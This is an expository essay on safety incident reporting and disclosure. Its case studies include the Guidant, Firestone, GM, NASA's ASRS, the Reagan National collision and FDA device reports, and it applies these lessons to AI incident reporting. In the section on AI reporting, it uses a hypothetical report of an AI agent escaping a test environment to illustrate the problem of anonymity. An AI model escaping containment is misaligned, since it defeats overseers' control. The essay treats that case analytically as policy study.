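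The case fits the model well. Guidant had reason to think *q* was low. People who receive defibrillators are already at risk of sudden death. Myerburg and colleagues note that when a patient dies, doctors may not suspect the device and often hear of the death only after the burial. *L* was large. American sales of Guidant's heart-rhythm devices in the last two quarters of 2005 were about $246 million lower than a year earlier, although Guidant would have lost some of those sales even if it had warned early. Boston Scientific had bought Guidant by the time the $296 million fell due, and paid it on Guidant's behalf.

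### Firestone's tyres and the TREAD Act

On 9 August 2000 the tyre maker Firestone recalled 14.4 million tyres, most of them fitted to Ford Explorers. The tread could peel away at speed, and some cars then rolled over. *Firestone Tire Recall*, a report for Congress (Rothberg, Bass and Thompson, 2001), cites 148 deaths and more than 500 injuries allegedly linked to the tyres.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, had opened a formal investigation only that May. Firestone had sold about 47 million of these tyres, and the agency had recorded 46 reports about them between 1991 and 1999. It screened 40,000 to 50,000 complaints a year, so about five a year on one line of tyres didn't stand out.

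There was better evidence abroad, where Ford had already replaced Firestone tyres in 16 countries, as a committee of the U.S. Congress noted. The American regulator, NHTSA, required manufacturers to notify it of safety defects, but its rules didn't appear to cover defects found abroad, so nobody had to tell it about the replacements. Critics said a 1966 law already gave NHTSA the power to monitor foreign recalls, and that the agency had failed to use it.

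Firestone also held claims data from customers whose tyres had failed. Ford said it hadn't known of a defect until Firestone gave it this confidential data in July 2000. Firestone said its usual measures of tyre performance had shown no problem, and that it turned to the claims because failure reports were growing. Joan Claybrook of the campaign group Public Citizen accused both companies of a decade-long cover-up, and pointed to Firestone documents showing a jump in tread-separation claims in 1997 and 1998. The dispute was over whether anyone at Firestone had understood the claims, and outsiders had no way to tell.

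Congress responded within three months. The U.S. Congress' *Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act* (2000) dealt with both gaps:

- A manufacturer that decides on a safety recall abroad, or learns that a foreign government has ordered one, must tell the regulator within five working days if it sells the same or a substantially similar product in the United States.
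- Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries "alleged or proven" to result from a possible defect, including those abroad that involve similar products.
- They must also supply claims data, along with details of customer campaigns and other repair programmes that fall short of a recall.

NHTSA had until June 2002 to write the detailed rules, and Warranty Week (2003) describes the result as a system of quarterly reports. Manufacturers now had to submit their claims whether or not they had concluded that anything was wrong. This nearly meets the condition in Grossman and Milgrom's argument, because the regulator knows the data exist and can ask about a missing report.

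The financial penalties were much weaker. The Act raised the maximum for a related series of violations from $925,000 to $15 million. Ford said the Firestone recall had cost it $500 million. If disclosure costs $500 million and the only penalty for silence is $15 million, a firm that considers only money stays silent even when it is certain to be caught. Lawsuits make *L* much larger than the fine. The Act also introduced prison sentences of up to 15 years, which a manager can't pass on to a successor, for individuals who deliberately misled the regulator about defects that had killed or seriously injured someone. It exempted people who hadn't known that the violation would lead to such an accident and who corrected their reports within a reasonable time.

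The Act's early warning rules had two weaknesses. They could not require a manufacturer to keep or submit records of information it didn't have, so a firm that collected less had less to report. The regulator also still had to make sense of what it received. GM did not recall cars for the ignition switch defect until 2014, although these rules were in force.

### Thresholds that wait for proof

Before the TREAD Act, a car maker's duty to notify the regulator began when the company itself determined that a safety defect existed. Until then, it could lawfully keep every complaint and claim private. GM's engineers classed stalling as an inconvenience, which also delayed the company's duty to report.

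A reporting threshold based on proven harm has much the same effect. If each failure of a device has a 5% chance of killing the user, and the maker doesn't have to report until someone dies, an average of 19 failures will come first, and the maker can lawfully keep them all to itself. If investigators trace only half of the deaths to the device, the average rises to 39 earlier failures, including, on average, one death that nobody connected with the fault.

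The words "alleged or proven" in the TREAD Act remove the need to establish the cause, which is often the slowest step, but the provision still applies only to deaths and serious injuries. The regulator learns of a tyre failure that hurts no one only if it appears in the statistics on claims and property damage, where it is easy to overlook.

Guidant's panel rejected the idea of setting a minimum number of failures that would oblige the company to warn doctors. It recommended that even a single event should go to an internal review body and a group of outside experts if it carried a risk of death or serious injury, had a known or suspected cause, and was likely to recur in other patients. The Prizm fault would probably have met this test in 2002, three years before Oukrop died. But whether an event is likely to recur is a matter of judgement, and a company that doesn't want to warn anyone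 can call it a one-off. For that reason the panel wanted the outside experts to be independent of the company's commercial interests.

### Lawsuits and written analysis

An engineer's written explanation of why a part is failing helps colleagues fix it, but may later help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove that the company knew about the fault. Scoop's *Boston Scientific Won Guident*, an opinion article that quotes The New York Times, describes how records from a Texas lawsuit showed Guidant executives debating whether to warn doctors about short circuits. Federal prosecutors then subpoenaed the records.

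In the model, a damning memo raises *L*. If it doubles the loss from 40 to 80, the firm should disclose at any *q* above 0.125 instead of 0.25. This is a good result once the memo exists, but a firm that foresees the problem can avoid creating one by never asking for the analysis, or by discussing the matter only in person. Punishing companies for what they knew can therefore discourage them from investigating. GM's advice to staff to write "issue" instead of "problem" was a mild form of the same caution.

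Companies can also put lawyers in charge of an investigation. In American law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company's employees and its lawyers made to get or give legal advice. The underlying facts aren't protected, so a court can still ask an engineer whether a switch failed. But the explanation of why it failed may stay secret, and lawyers who want to preserve the privilege have reason to restrict who inside the company sees it.

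The best evidence on how this affects written analysis comes from data breaches. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed lawyers, insurers and technical investigators for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often told investigators to leave out recommendations, or not to write a final report, in case a court later ordered the company to hand the report over. Interviews can't show how often this happens, and the incentives in engineering firms may differ. But without a written report, a breached company will find it harder to fix the weakness, and other companies have no analysis to learn from.

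Abolishing legal privilege might make matters worse, because some companies would investigate less if every interview could be used in court. Companies can also choose to publish what their lawyers find. GM released Valukas's report in 2014, although a federal judge later let the company withhold his team's interview notes from people who were suing it.

### AI incidents in securities filings

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must tell investors about *material* matters, which broadly means those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026, *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*) tested how often AI incidents appear in these disclosures. The study matched 307 incidents, dated from 2019 to 2026, to 21 listed companies. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn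 mainly from news reports. For each incident, the researchers searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months.

| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related lawsuit or investigation only | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

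An investor could identify seven of the 307 incidents, or 2.3%. Most of the seven involved large sums or formal legal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy homes, and GM reported $478 million for restructuring its driverless-car unit, Cruise. The seven included none of the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI.

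Investors learned little from the general language, which matched both the technology and the type of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. A warning that AI products may make mistakes also reads the same whether or not the company has just had an incident, so the company gets the benefit of the doubt that Dye described.

These figures don't show that companies broke the law or kept the incidents secret. Most of the incidents had already been in the news, and many were probably too small to matter to investors in a company the size of Alphabet, Google's parent. Chincholikar and Chawla did not search press releases, company websites or earnings calls. Their sample also leaves out privately held companies, and four firms (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft) account for 238 of the 307 incidents.

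The study treats seven as an upper bound on the disclosures it found, because a second coder disagreed with the classification of all three incidents in the lawsuit category. The search may also have missed some disclosures. Reading the full filings for 40 of the remaining incidents turned up none, but a sample that small can't rule out a miss rate of about 7%. At that rate the true total would be closer to 29, still under a tenth of the incidents.

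Because the database relies on publicity, the study can't measure how often companies withhold incidents that nobody outside has noticed. It does show that securities filings are a poor place to look for early warnings about AI. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding AI risks to these filings and cites a 2023 rule that requires companies to report material cyber events within four days. A similar rule for AI would speed up the disclosure of expensive failures, but it wouldn't cover most near misses, because an event that cost the company nothing is seldom material to its investors.

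## Confidential reporting and protection from punishment

Trans World Airlines Flight 514 hit a mountain in northern Virginia on 1 December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. The crew were flying in cloud, still a long way from Dulles Airport, when a controller cleared them for the approach. They took this to mean they could descend at once to 1,800 feet, the height for a later part of the route. The captain noticed that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for the stretch they were on, where the ground rose almost to 1,800 feet, but after discussing it with his crew he decided the clearance allowed them to go lower.

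About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach. They landed safely and realised what they had done only when they reread the chart. The crew reported the mistake because United had recently set up a scheme that let pilots report anonymously without fear of punishment. United then sent its pilots a notice about checking minimum altitudes, but TWA's pilots never saw it.

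NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) notes that United did tell the regulator, the FAA. Its representative spoke to FAA staff at Dulles and understood that controllers would start giving the clearance closer to the airport. But United made no formal recommendation, because its other pilots had read the chart correctly when the company asked them to. According to US Deadly Events' *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA*, the Air Force and TWA itself had also told the FAA that pilots could misread the phrase "cleared for the approach". FAA witnesses later testified that they knew of no such misunderstanding. A national reporting system might have spread United's notice to other airlines, but someone would still have had to persuade the FAA to change the wording.

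### Why pilots report to NASA

The FAA opened its own reporting programme in the spring of 1975. It promised not to discipline people who reported an incident within five days, except for offences such as recklessness or crime. The programme failed, and Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces much of the distrust of it to an earlier FAA study of near collisions, whose contributors believed that the agency had withheld, manipulated or left out their data. The FAA could also fine pilots or suspend their licences, so a pilot who reported a mistake had to trust officials not to act on the report.

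The FAA therefore asked NASA to collect the reports. NASA could not punish pilots, and its Ames Research Center already studied human error in flying. If NASA kept the names, pilots no longer had to trust the FAA not to punish them. Connell, a later director of the system, told the pilots' association AOPA that it was important for the rules to name NASA as the recipient instead of an unspecified third party.

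Aviation organisations agreed to recommend the scheme after NASA and the FAA promised to keep airlines' names and aircraft models out of the database. Leaving out the model makes it harder to find a fault that affects only one type of aircraft. By 1996 NASA was naming models in its alerts, including one about a faulty autopilot gyroscope in a Boeing 747.

### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

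The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe its current procedure.

1. Anyone involved in aviation can file a report, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators. The reporter's name and contact details go on a detachable identification strip.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with copies to the FAA and the names still attached.
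3. If the report describes a serious hazard, NASA removes the identifying details and sends an alert to an organisation that can deal with it.
4. An analyst may telephone the reporter to ask for more detail.
5. NASA returns the strip to the reporter, stamped with the date as proof of filing, and keeps no copy. It removes other identifying details and destroys the original report.
6. Analysts code the reports they select for fuller study and put them in a public database.

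The analysts are pilots and retired controllers and mechanics, so they can ask expert questions. Eisenbraun notes that in 1979 about 16% of reports needed a call, and analysts reached about 70% of those reporters. Reynard explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that the system's mandate forbids analysts from checking a report with anyone except the reporter. The database therefore contains reporters' unverified accounts of what happened.

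Reynard, who directed the system from 1980 to 1996, distinguishes two protections. *Use immunity* means that the FAA will not seek a report or use it to punish anyone. *Transactional immunity* means that the FAA waives the penalty for the violation itself, even if it learns of the violation from another source. To qualify for the waiver, a person must meet four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
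- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person filed within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Suppose a pilot accidentally climbs above the assigned altitude and reports it. If radar recorded the climb, the FAA can still enter a violation on the pilot's record, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot produces the stamped strip from the report and meets the other conditions. If radar missed the climb, the FAA will not learn from the report who made the mistake.

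Under the earlier model of disclosure, filing a report takes a pilot only a few minutes and reduces the loss if the mistake comes out, so it makes sense even when discovery is unlikely. The incentive is strongest for mistakes that somebody else may have seen. In *Conclusions*, the final chapter of his book on incident reporting, Johnson notes that people often explain aviation's success by saying that pilots report because a colleague or a tracking system may have caught them.

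The system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, up from about 400 when it began, and has received over 2.3 million in all (NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026)). Some reports are copies that airlines forward from their own schemes. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports, of which airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695, flight attendants 1,302, controllers 266 and mechanics 260.

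Few reports lead to an alert. From 2014 to 2023 NASA received about 928,000 reports and issued 1,556 alerts, or about one for every 600 reports. The rate was about one in 11 in the system's first quarter, when analysts sent 130 alerts from 1,464 reports and received responses to 108 of the alerts (*NASA aviation safety reporting system*). Many reports may now describe hazards that NASA has already raised, so the lower rate doesn't show that aviation has become safer.

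NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert. In 2023 it warned Los Angeles International Airport about confusing taxiway markings. The airport replied that the area met its standards, but agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway.

### Airline safety action programmes

Many American airlines also run their own confidential schemes, called Aviation Safety Action Programs. The airline, the employees' union and the FAA sign an agreement, and a committee with one member from each party reviews the reports. The committee might recommend more training for a pilot or a change to an airline procedure. The FAA gives limited immunity to employees who file reports.

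| | NASA's system | An airline programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews reports | NASA's analysts | The airline, the union and the FAA |
| Who can correct the hazard | Whoever receives NASA's alert | Often the airline itself |
| Who can learn from reports | Anyone, through the public database | That airline, unless it shares them |

An airline programme can fix a local problem faster because the people who run the operation are directly involved. It can also collect reports about the airline's own procedures that staff might not send to a national system. But NASA's paper *ASRS* warns that reporters may be less candid and that companies may suppress reports that make them look bad. Other airlines also miss out on the information, as they did with United's scheme in 1974. Most airline programmes support sharing their data with NASA.

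Some internal systems fail before anyone reviews a report. Johnson describes a Canadian corporal who submitted four legitimate hazard reports. Supervisors registered none of them and tore up two. A second channel outside the chain of command would have given the corporal another way to raise the alarm.

### Just culture

Both kinds of scheme need a rule for deciding which mistakes to forgive. In a *just culture*, an organisation does not punish people for honest errors that are reasonable given their training and experience, but does punish gross negligence and deliberate violations. The pilots who misread the Dulles clearance made an honest error, whereas a pilot who knowingly ignored the minimum altitude to save time would have been reckless.

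The cases in between are harder. Suppose a mechanic skips an inspection step that everyone in the hangar skips. One common test is to ask whether a colleague with similar skills would probably have done the same in that situation. If so, punishing the mechanic will do little, because the next one will skip the step too. But the test can also excuse a group that has gradually come to accept a danger, as NASA's managers did with the O-rings. Managers can choose not to punish the mechanic and still require everyone in the hangar to do the step.

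In a just culture, people can report without fear and are blamed only where blame is justified. Lord Cullen favoured this over a no-blame culture in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which killed 31 people in London in 1999 after a train passed a red signal. *Conclusions* gives his estimate that investigators had attributed about 85% of earlier incidents in which trains passed red signals to driver error. He suspected that the no-blame culture had contributed. Drivers who expected no punishment readily accepted responsibility, so investigators had less reason to look for deeper causes.

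### Evidence that protection works

The best evidence from the United States that independence encourages reporting comes from comparing the two schemes of 1975 and 1976. Both offered a waiver to people who reported within five days, but reports arrived in large numbers only after NASA took over. The change of recipient probably mattered a great deal, but the pilots' and controllers' organisations had also agreed by then to promote the scheme.

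In 2001, Denmark changed its law so that air traffic controllers could report incidents confidentially and without punishment. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg of Naviair, the Danish air traffic service, wrote that reports rose from 15 in the year before the change to about 980 in the first year after it. The law also made reporting compulsory, so the increase wasn't due to immunity alone.

Showing that these reports prevent accidents is much harder. NASA says its system contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight. Reynard thought it reasonable to assume that the system had saved lives, but conceded that nobody can document an accident that didn't happen. Eisenbraun reports that when evaluators asked about the system's benefits in 1979, aviation groups named significant ones, while the FAA's answers were largely negative. Neither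 side was neutral, because they were fighting over immunity at the time.

Accident rates can't settle the question either, because the crash of Flight 514 also led the FAA to require ground-proximity warning systems on airliners. If fewer airliners flew into mountains afterwards, the new equipment could explain much of the improvement.

American railways tried to copy the aviation model, but many of their workers feared reporting even their own injuries. The Federal Railroad Administration had found that some avoided medical treatment that would have made an injury reportable, because they expected harassment or discipline. The agency set up the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, in which NASA received the reports and teams from labour, management and the regulator reviewed them.

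Joyce Ranney and colleagues evaluated the railway pilot sites for the regulator and published their results in 2019. They found signs of better safety and better relations between workers and managers. This is encouraging but weak evidence of an effect on accidents, because there were only a few sites and all had volunteered, so their managers may already have been trying to improve.

Participation was also low, with only 23 of about 800 American railways having joined by a 2022 count cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026). Some railways later withdrew because they thought the system ineffective. The low participation shows that a regulator can copy aviation's procedures without winning the industry's support. But Wei and Heim go too far in concluding that the aviation model has not succeeded elsewhere, since the system may still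 have worked at the railways that used it.

### Rates, wrongdoing and secrecy

Voluntary reports can't show how often incidents happen, in aviation or in hospitals. For example, controllers supplied only 3% of NASA's reports in February 2026, but they have their own reporting programme, and the FAA's waiver for pilots doesn't apply to controllers covered by that programme. Twenty reports of the same hazard do show that it has affected people at least twenty times, and one report of a hazard like the Dulles approach should be enough to prompt a correction.

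To estimate how often hazards occur, researchers need to question a random sample. NASA, which pilots trusted to keep their names secret, did this from 2001 to 2004, interviewing more than 20,000 pilots about the hazards they had met. In 2007 it refused to give the results to the Associated Press, saying they could harm public confidence in airlines and the airlines' business. It released edited data after criticism from Congress.

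Some secrecy is necessary, but schemes differ in how much they impose. ASRS publishes many reports without names, while an airline programme may publish nothing. Destroying the original reports protects the people who filed them, but nobody can later use them to check a claim or trace who knew about a hazard. Confidential reporting therefore can't replace accident investigations or mandatory disclosure, where the public needs to know which company was responsible.

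The FAA objected mainly that immunity protected people who deserved punishment. Under the original rules, one timely report could protect everyone involved in an incident. Langhorne Bond, the FAA administrator, called this "blanket immunity" and tried to abolish it in 1979. Pilots' groups protested, and the two sides compromised on narrower terms, much like today's. The number of reports kept growing, reaching 2,568 in March 1996. This growth fits Reynard's view that a reporting system might survive without a waiver of penalties, but not if the regulator used reports as evidence.

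The narrower terms leave some wrongdoing unpunished. A careless pilot with no finding of a violation in the past five years can escape a suspension by filing a form. In return, the FAA may learn of a hazard that could have led careful pilots into the same error. The exchange looks worthwhile for honest errors, and the terms exclude deliberate violations.

### Confidential reporting in hospitals

The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for American military veterans, had NASA operate a confidential reporting system modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). But hospitals differ from airlines in ways that weaken the protection for people who report.

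A colleague can often identify a reporter from the story alone. If a report describes a drug error on a particular ward at night, only three or four people could have written it, and Johnson notes that others can work out who did by elimination. Removing the ward, the hour and the drug would protect the reporter but leave little to learn from the report.

Some professions also report more than others. In one British intensive care unit, nurses filed 621 reports and doctors 77, although a shift had up to eight nurses and four doctors. Nurses see more errors because they spend more time with patients, but the imbalance means the system reveals more about bedside care than about planning and diagnosis.

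A regulator's waiver is also less valuable to a doctor who mainly fears a lawsuit. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law kept their reports out of court. In 2005 Congress created this protection for safety information that hospitals send to approved patient safety organisations. It does not cover the patient's original medical record, which an injured patient can still use as evidence. Yet the hospital studies showed that much harm still went unreported years later.

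### Who would report in AI

The designers of an AI scheme would have to decide whether to collect reports from employees or from companies. Engineers at AI developers don't hold a licence that a regulator could suspend, as pilots do, so waiving penalties would offer them little. They are more likely to fear being fired or sued for revealing company secrets. Protection has to come from employment law and from limits on confidentiality agreements. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) supports whistleblower protections, as well as safe harbours for outsiders who test AI models.

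Anonymity is also harder to provide in AI than in aviation. Thousands of airline pilots report each month, many flying similar aircraft on similar routes. Suppose six companies train the most capable AI models, and someone reports that an AI agent escaped from a test environment. A reader who guesses at random has a one in six chance of naming the company. If the report includes the month and the type of test, only one company may fit, and only a few of its employees may have seen the event.

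A receiving body could publish the hazard and its remedy without describing the event, or wait until several companies had reported something similar. But a general warning may be too vague to use, and a delayed one may arrive after the accident. The body could also send the technical details privately to other developers, although they might still guess the source.

Wei and Heim give other reasons to doubt that the aviation model would transfer to AI. AI developers compete closely and have been reluctant to share information about their models. They have almost no unions to negotiate an agreement like those behind the airline programmes. A regulator that worked as closely with AI developers as the FAA does with airlines might come to serve the developers' interests.

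If companies do the reporting, it may be better to give up anonymity and rely on a safe harbour. The FAA has one for companies, under which the agency knows the company's identity throughout. An airline that discovers its own violation can avoid a civil penalty if the violation was inadvertent and the airline reports it before the FAA finds out, stops it immediately and fixes the cause.

Protection from punishment can go wrong, as it did with Southwest Airlines. In March 2007 the airline disclosed that it had missed mandatory inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 aircraft, but it kept flying them for more than a week. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure anyway. In 2008, after two FAA inspectors objected and Congress investigated, the agency proposed a $10.2 million fine.

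An AI developer seeking similar protection should have to suspend the affected system or test until it has controlled the hazard. Someone who doesn't work with the company every day should check that the hazard is under control. The reporting deadline should run from when the company should have noticed the incident, as it does for pilots. Otherwise a developer could delay its duty to report by not reading its logs.

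## How receiving bodies miss or find patterns in reports

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. Airline pilots had reported close calls with helicopters there for years through confidential schemes, and the FAA's computers had recorded thousands more. The warning failed at the last two stages of the path, where a receiving body has to analyse the reports and someone with enough power has to act.

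### The collision near Reagan National Airport

The helicopter was following the Potomac River on Route 4, an FAA helicopter route with a maximum height of 200 feet. The jet was about to land on runway 33. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reported that a helicopter at the maximum height could be only about 75 feet from a plane approaching that runway (NTSB, 2025). It called this an "intolerable risk". On the night of the crash, the helicopter was flying above the maximum height, and the two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

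Homendy (2026), the board's chair, later gave Congress its full analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, which describes several sets of records from before the crash.

| Record | What it contained | Who used it before the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' confidential reports | About 18 close calls with helicopters a year | The airline reviewed its own pilots' reports; the FAA had limited access |
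| Cockpit collision-avoidance warnings, picked up by ground receivers | About 15 a month within 10 nautical miles | Nobody monitored them actively |
| The FAA's automated risk system | About 390 encounters a month within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | FAA staff reviewed the encounters it flagged |
| Radar tracks | 348 passes within 500 feet on two helicopter routes since 2018 | The FAA had not used them for this purpose |

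Michigan Public (2025) gives the totals behind the 390 a month. Between October 2021 and December 2024, there were 15,214 such encounters, while commercial aircraft took off or landed 944,179 times. In 85 of the encounters, or about two a month, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

The FAA's automated system flagged 874 encounters around the airport for review between June 2022 and May 2025. The reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none of the 874 as a near midair collision. But aircraft could pass very close without breaking a rule, because controllers routinely let helicopter pilots keep their own distance from a plane once they said they could see it. The reviewers also didn't normally search the voluntary reports, in which pilots described close calls in the same airspace.

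Nobody else had enough of the data to make up for this. The jet's operator, PSA Airlines, couldn't see the radar tracks or the automated system's output. The Army didn't take part in the programme through which the FAA and airlines share safety data, and it didn't monitor its helicopters' flight data. Helicopter crews often didn't know they had set off a warning in an airliner's cockpit. When one helicopter operator found out, it changed its procedures.

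After a near miss in almost the same place in 2013, a group of the tower's controllers proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4, and they repeated the proposal in later years. The FAA didn't adopt it. The controllers also asked for "hotspots" on the helicopter chart to warn pilots, but the FAA refused because the term applied to movements on the ground.

The board concluded that the FAA's air traffic organisation had many opportunities to identify the risk, but its analysis missed it. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* includes the failure to evaluate available data and act on recommendations in the probable cause of the accident. Homendy told reporters that the FAA "could have used [the data] any time", according to FlightGlobal.

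More than 15,000 encounters had ended without a collision, and nobody could say whether that number was unusual, because the FAA had no standard measure for comparing airports. Even without one, anyone who compared the height of Route 4 with the approach to runway 33 could have seen before the collision that the gap was dangerously small. The FAA's rules required an annual review of helicopter routes, but the agency couldn't show that it had carried one out for Washington.

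After the crash, CBS News analysed FAA data and found that helicopters on similar missions had come within 1,000 feet of other aircraft 687 times in 52 months. CBS could do this calculation once it knew what to look for. The board has recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them, so that outsiders could look for patterns before an accident. It also wants the FAA to notify everyone involved in an encounter while the data still exist.

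### How the road-safety regulator missed the GM switch

Between 2003 and 2013, GM sent NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports on models that GM later recalled for a weak ignition switch. The public sent thousands of complaints about the same models. Not all of these concerned the switch, but the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) found that some described the fault exactly. By the time of that audit, GM's compensation fund had accepted 114 death claims, far more than the 13 deaths linked to the switch when the recall began. The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations* (2015) puts the death toll at 124 or more.

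Reports of the same problem ended up in different categories. Manufacturers had to choose among 24 codes, though a car may have more than 15,000 components. When a GM employee reported knocking the key with a knee and stalling a Cobalt on a highway, GM filed the report under "Engine and Engine Cooling". It filed a similar report under "Electrical" and a service bulletin on the problem under "Steering". The regulator's contractors filed a Saturn driver's complaint under headlight switches. An analyst who searched any one category would have found only a fraction of the reports.

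In February 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal crash wrote that the key had probably slipped out of position and that this had stopped the airbags from inflating. The trooper's report cited five complaints about the ignition switch from the website of the regulator, NHTSA. Two NHTSA employees read the report that year, but neither noted the link between the key's position and the airbags.

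That November a panel at the agency considered investigating the airbags and decided not to. Its members believed that the airbags hadn't deployed because the drivers weren't wearing seatbelts and the cars had left the road. An airbag specialist also argued that the cars drew complaints at about the same rate as similar models. The panel wanted someone to keep monitoring the problem, but the employee assigned to do so left in 2008 and nobody took over.

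One person at the agency spent roughly half of each working day screening about 330 complaints, or about 45 seconds on each, and set aside about 90% of them. The agency also ran statistical tests on manufacturers' reports without first working out what the results would look like if no car had a defect, so it couldn't tell a real pattern from chance. From 2012 GM sent most of its documents as .docx files, which one of the tests couldn't process. Largely for this reason, staff read only one of 13 reports that may have concerned the switch, and they noticed the omission only after the recall.

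The auditors already knew the cause, which makes missed clues easier to find, and they didn't examine whether GM had told the regulator everything. The airbag specialist's comparison with similar cars was also a sensible check. But it compared complaints about airbags, and the more distinctive symptom was an engine that cut out when a knee touched the key. Comparing those complaints might have given a different answer, but they were filed under the wrong codes, so somebody would have had to gather them first.

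NHTSA also had the power to inspect manufacturers' records but had never used it to check their early warning reports. The head of its defects office told the auditors that it relied on an "honor system". Another manufacturer admitted in 2014 that it had left out about 1,700 death and injury claims.

### Device reports that doctors could not see

An FDA scheme kept reports on medical devices from the public even when manufacturers filed them properly. Manufacturers normally report each injury or malfunction separately, and the reports appear in the public MAUDE database. Under "alternative summary reporting", according to Medical Device Network, they could instead send the agency private quarterly spreadsheets summarising common problems. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* revealed that manufacturers had reported at least 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016.

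After seeing a surgical stapler malfunction, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski surveyed leading surgeons about such malfunctions. More than two-thirds had experienced one or knew a colleague who had. Doctors who checked MAUDE to find out whether a fault was common could not see the reports in the private collection.

The FDA said the scheme was for "well-understood" events and freed staff to look for new dangers, according to KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database*. This aim was reasonable, since the collection held 2.1 million reports on dental implants alone and reading them one at a time would reveal little. But a surgeon choosing a stapler may not know about a problem that the FDA understands. A spreadsheet row may also omit the detail that would show an old problem had a new cause.

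The FDA ended the scheme in 2019 and released more than six million reports, dating from 1999 onwards according to ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*. The agency could have saved nearly as much work as the scheme did, with far less secrecy, by publishing the quarterly totals beside the individual reports.

### Comparing a drug with other drugs

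Drug regulators also receive far more reports than anyone can read closely, and they rarely know how many patients took each drug. *Disproportionality analysis* doesn't require that number. Regulators use it to check whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug, compared with reports about other drugs.

Suppose a database holds 100,000 reports, of which 1,000 concern a new drug.

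| | Liver failure | Any other event |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | *a* = 20 | *b* = 980 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 100 | *d* = 98,900 |

The *proportional reporting ratio*, or PRR, divides the share of liver failure among the new drug's reports by its share among all the others:

PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)] = (20/1,000) / (100/99,000) ≈ 19.8.

If the new drug's reports had the same mix of events as other drugs' reports, about one would mention liver failure. Instead, 20 do, which is too many to attribute to chance (the 95% range for the ratio is roughly 12 to 32). A single liver failure among 50 reports would give the same ratio of 19.8 but would be very weak evidence. Stephen Evans, Patrick Waller and Susan Davis described the method in 2001 using British data. For this reason, they flagged a drug only if it had at least three reports of the event, a PRR of at least 2 and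 a sufficiently high score on a test for chance.

The PRR depends on what people choose to report, about this drug and about every other drug in the database, so a PRR of 19.8 doesn't mean that the drug makes liver failure 20 times as likely. Each of the following changes could happen even if the drug's real danger stayed the same.

| What changes | New figures | PRR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 19.8 |
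| News coverage doubles the reports of liver failure on the drug | *a* = 40 | 38.8 |
| The maker forwards 9,000 reports of minor complaints | *b* = 9,980 | 1.98 |
| An older drug notorious for liver damage accounts for 1,900 more of the other reports | *c* = 2,000, *d* = 97,000 | 0.99 |

In the last two cases, the drug falls below the threshold of 2 and the analyst sees no signal. Moving routine reports into a private collection would also distort the ratio by changing the mix of reports that remain. The ratio can also mislead if doctors give a drug mainly to people with liver disease, because liver failure will appear in its reports however safe the drug is.

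A high ratio is therefore a reason for a clinician to read the reports. The clinician checks whether the illness began after the patient took the drug, whether it eased when the patient stopped, and whether alcohol or another medicine could explain it. Evans, Waller and Davis reviewed 481 signals for 15 newly marketed drugs. About 70% were side effects already known, 13% probably came from the patients' underlying illness, and 17% needed further investigation. The known side effects show that the method finds real side effects, but they also take up most of the reviewers' time.

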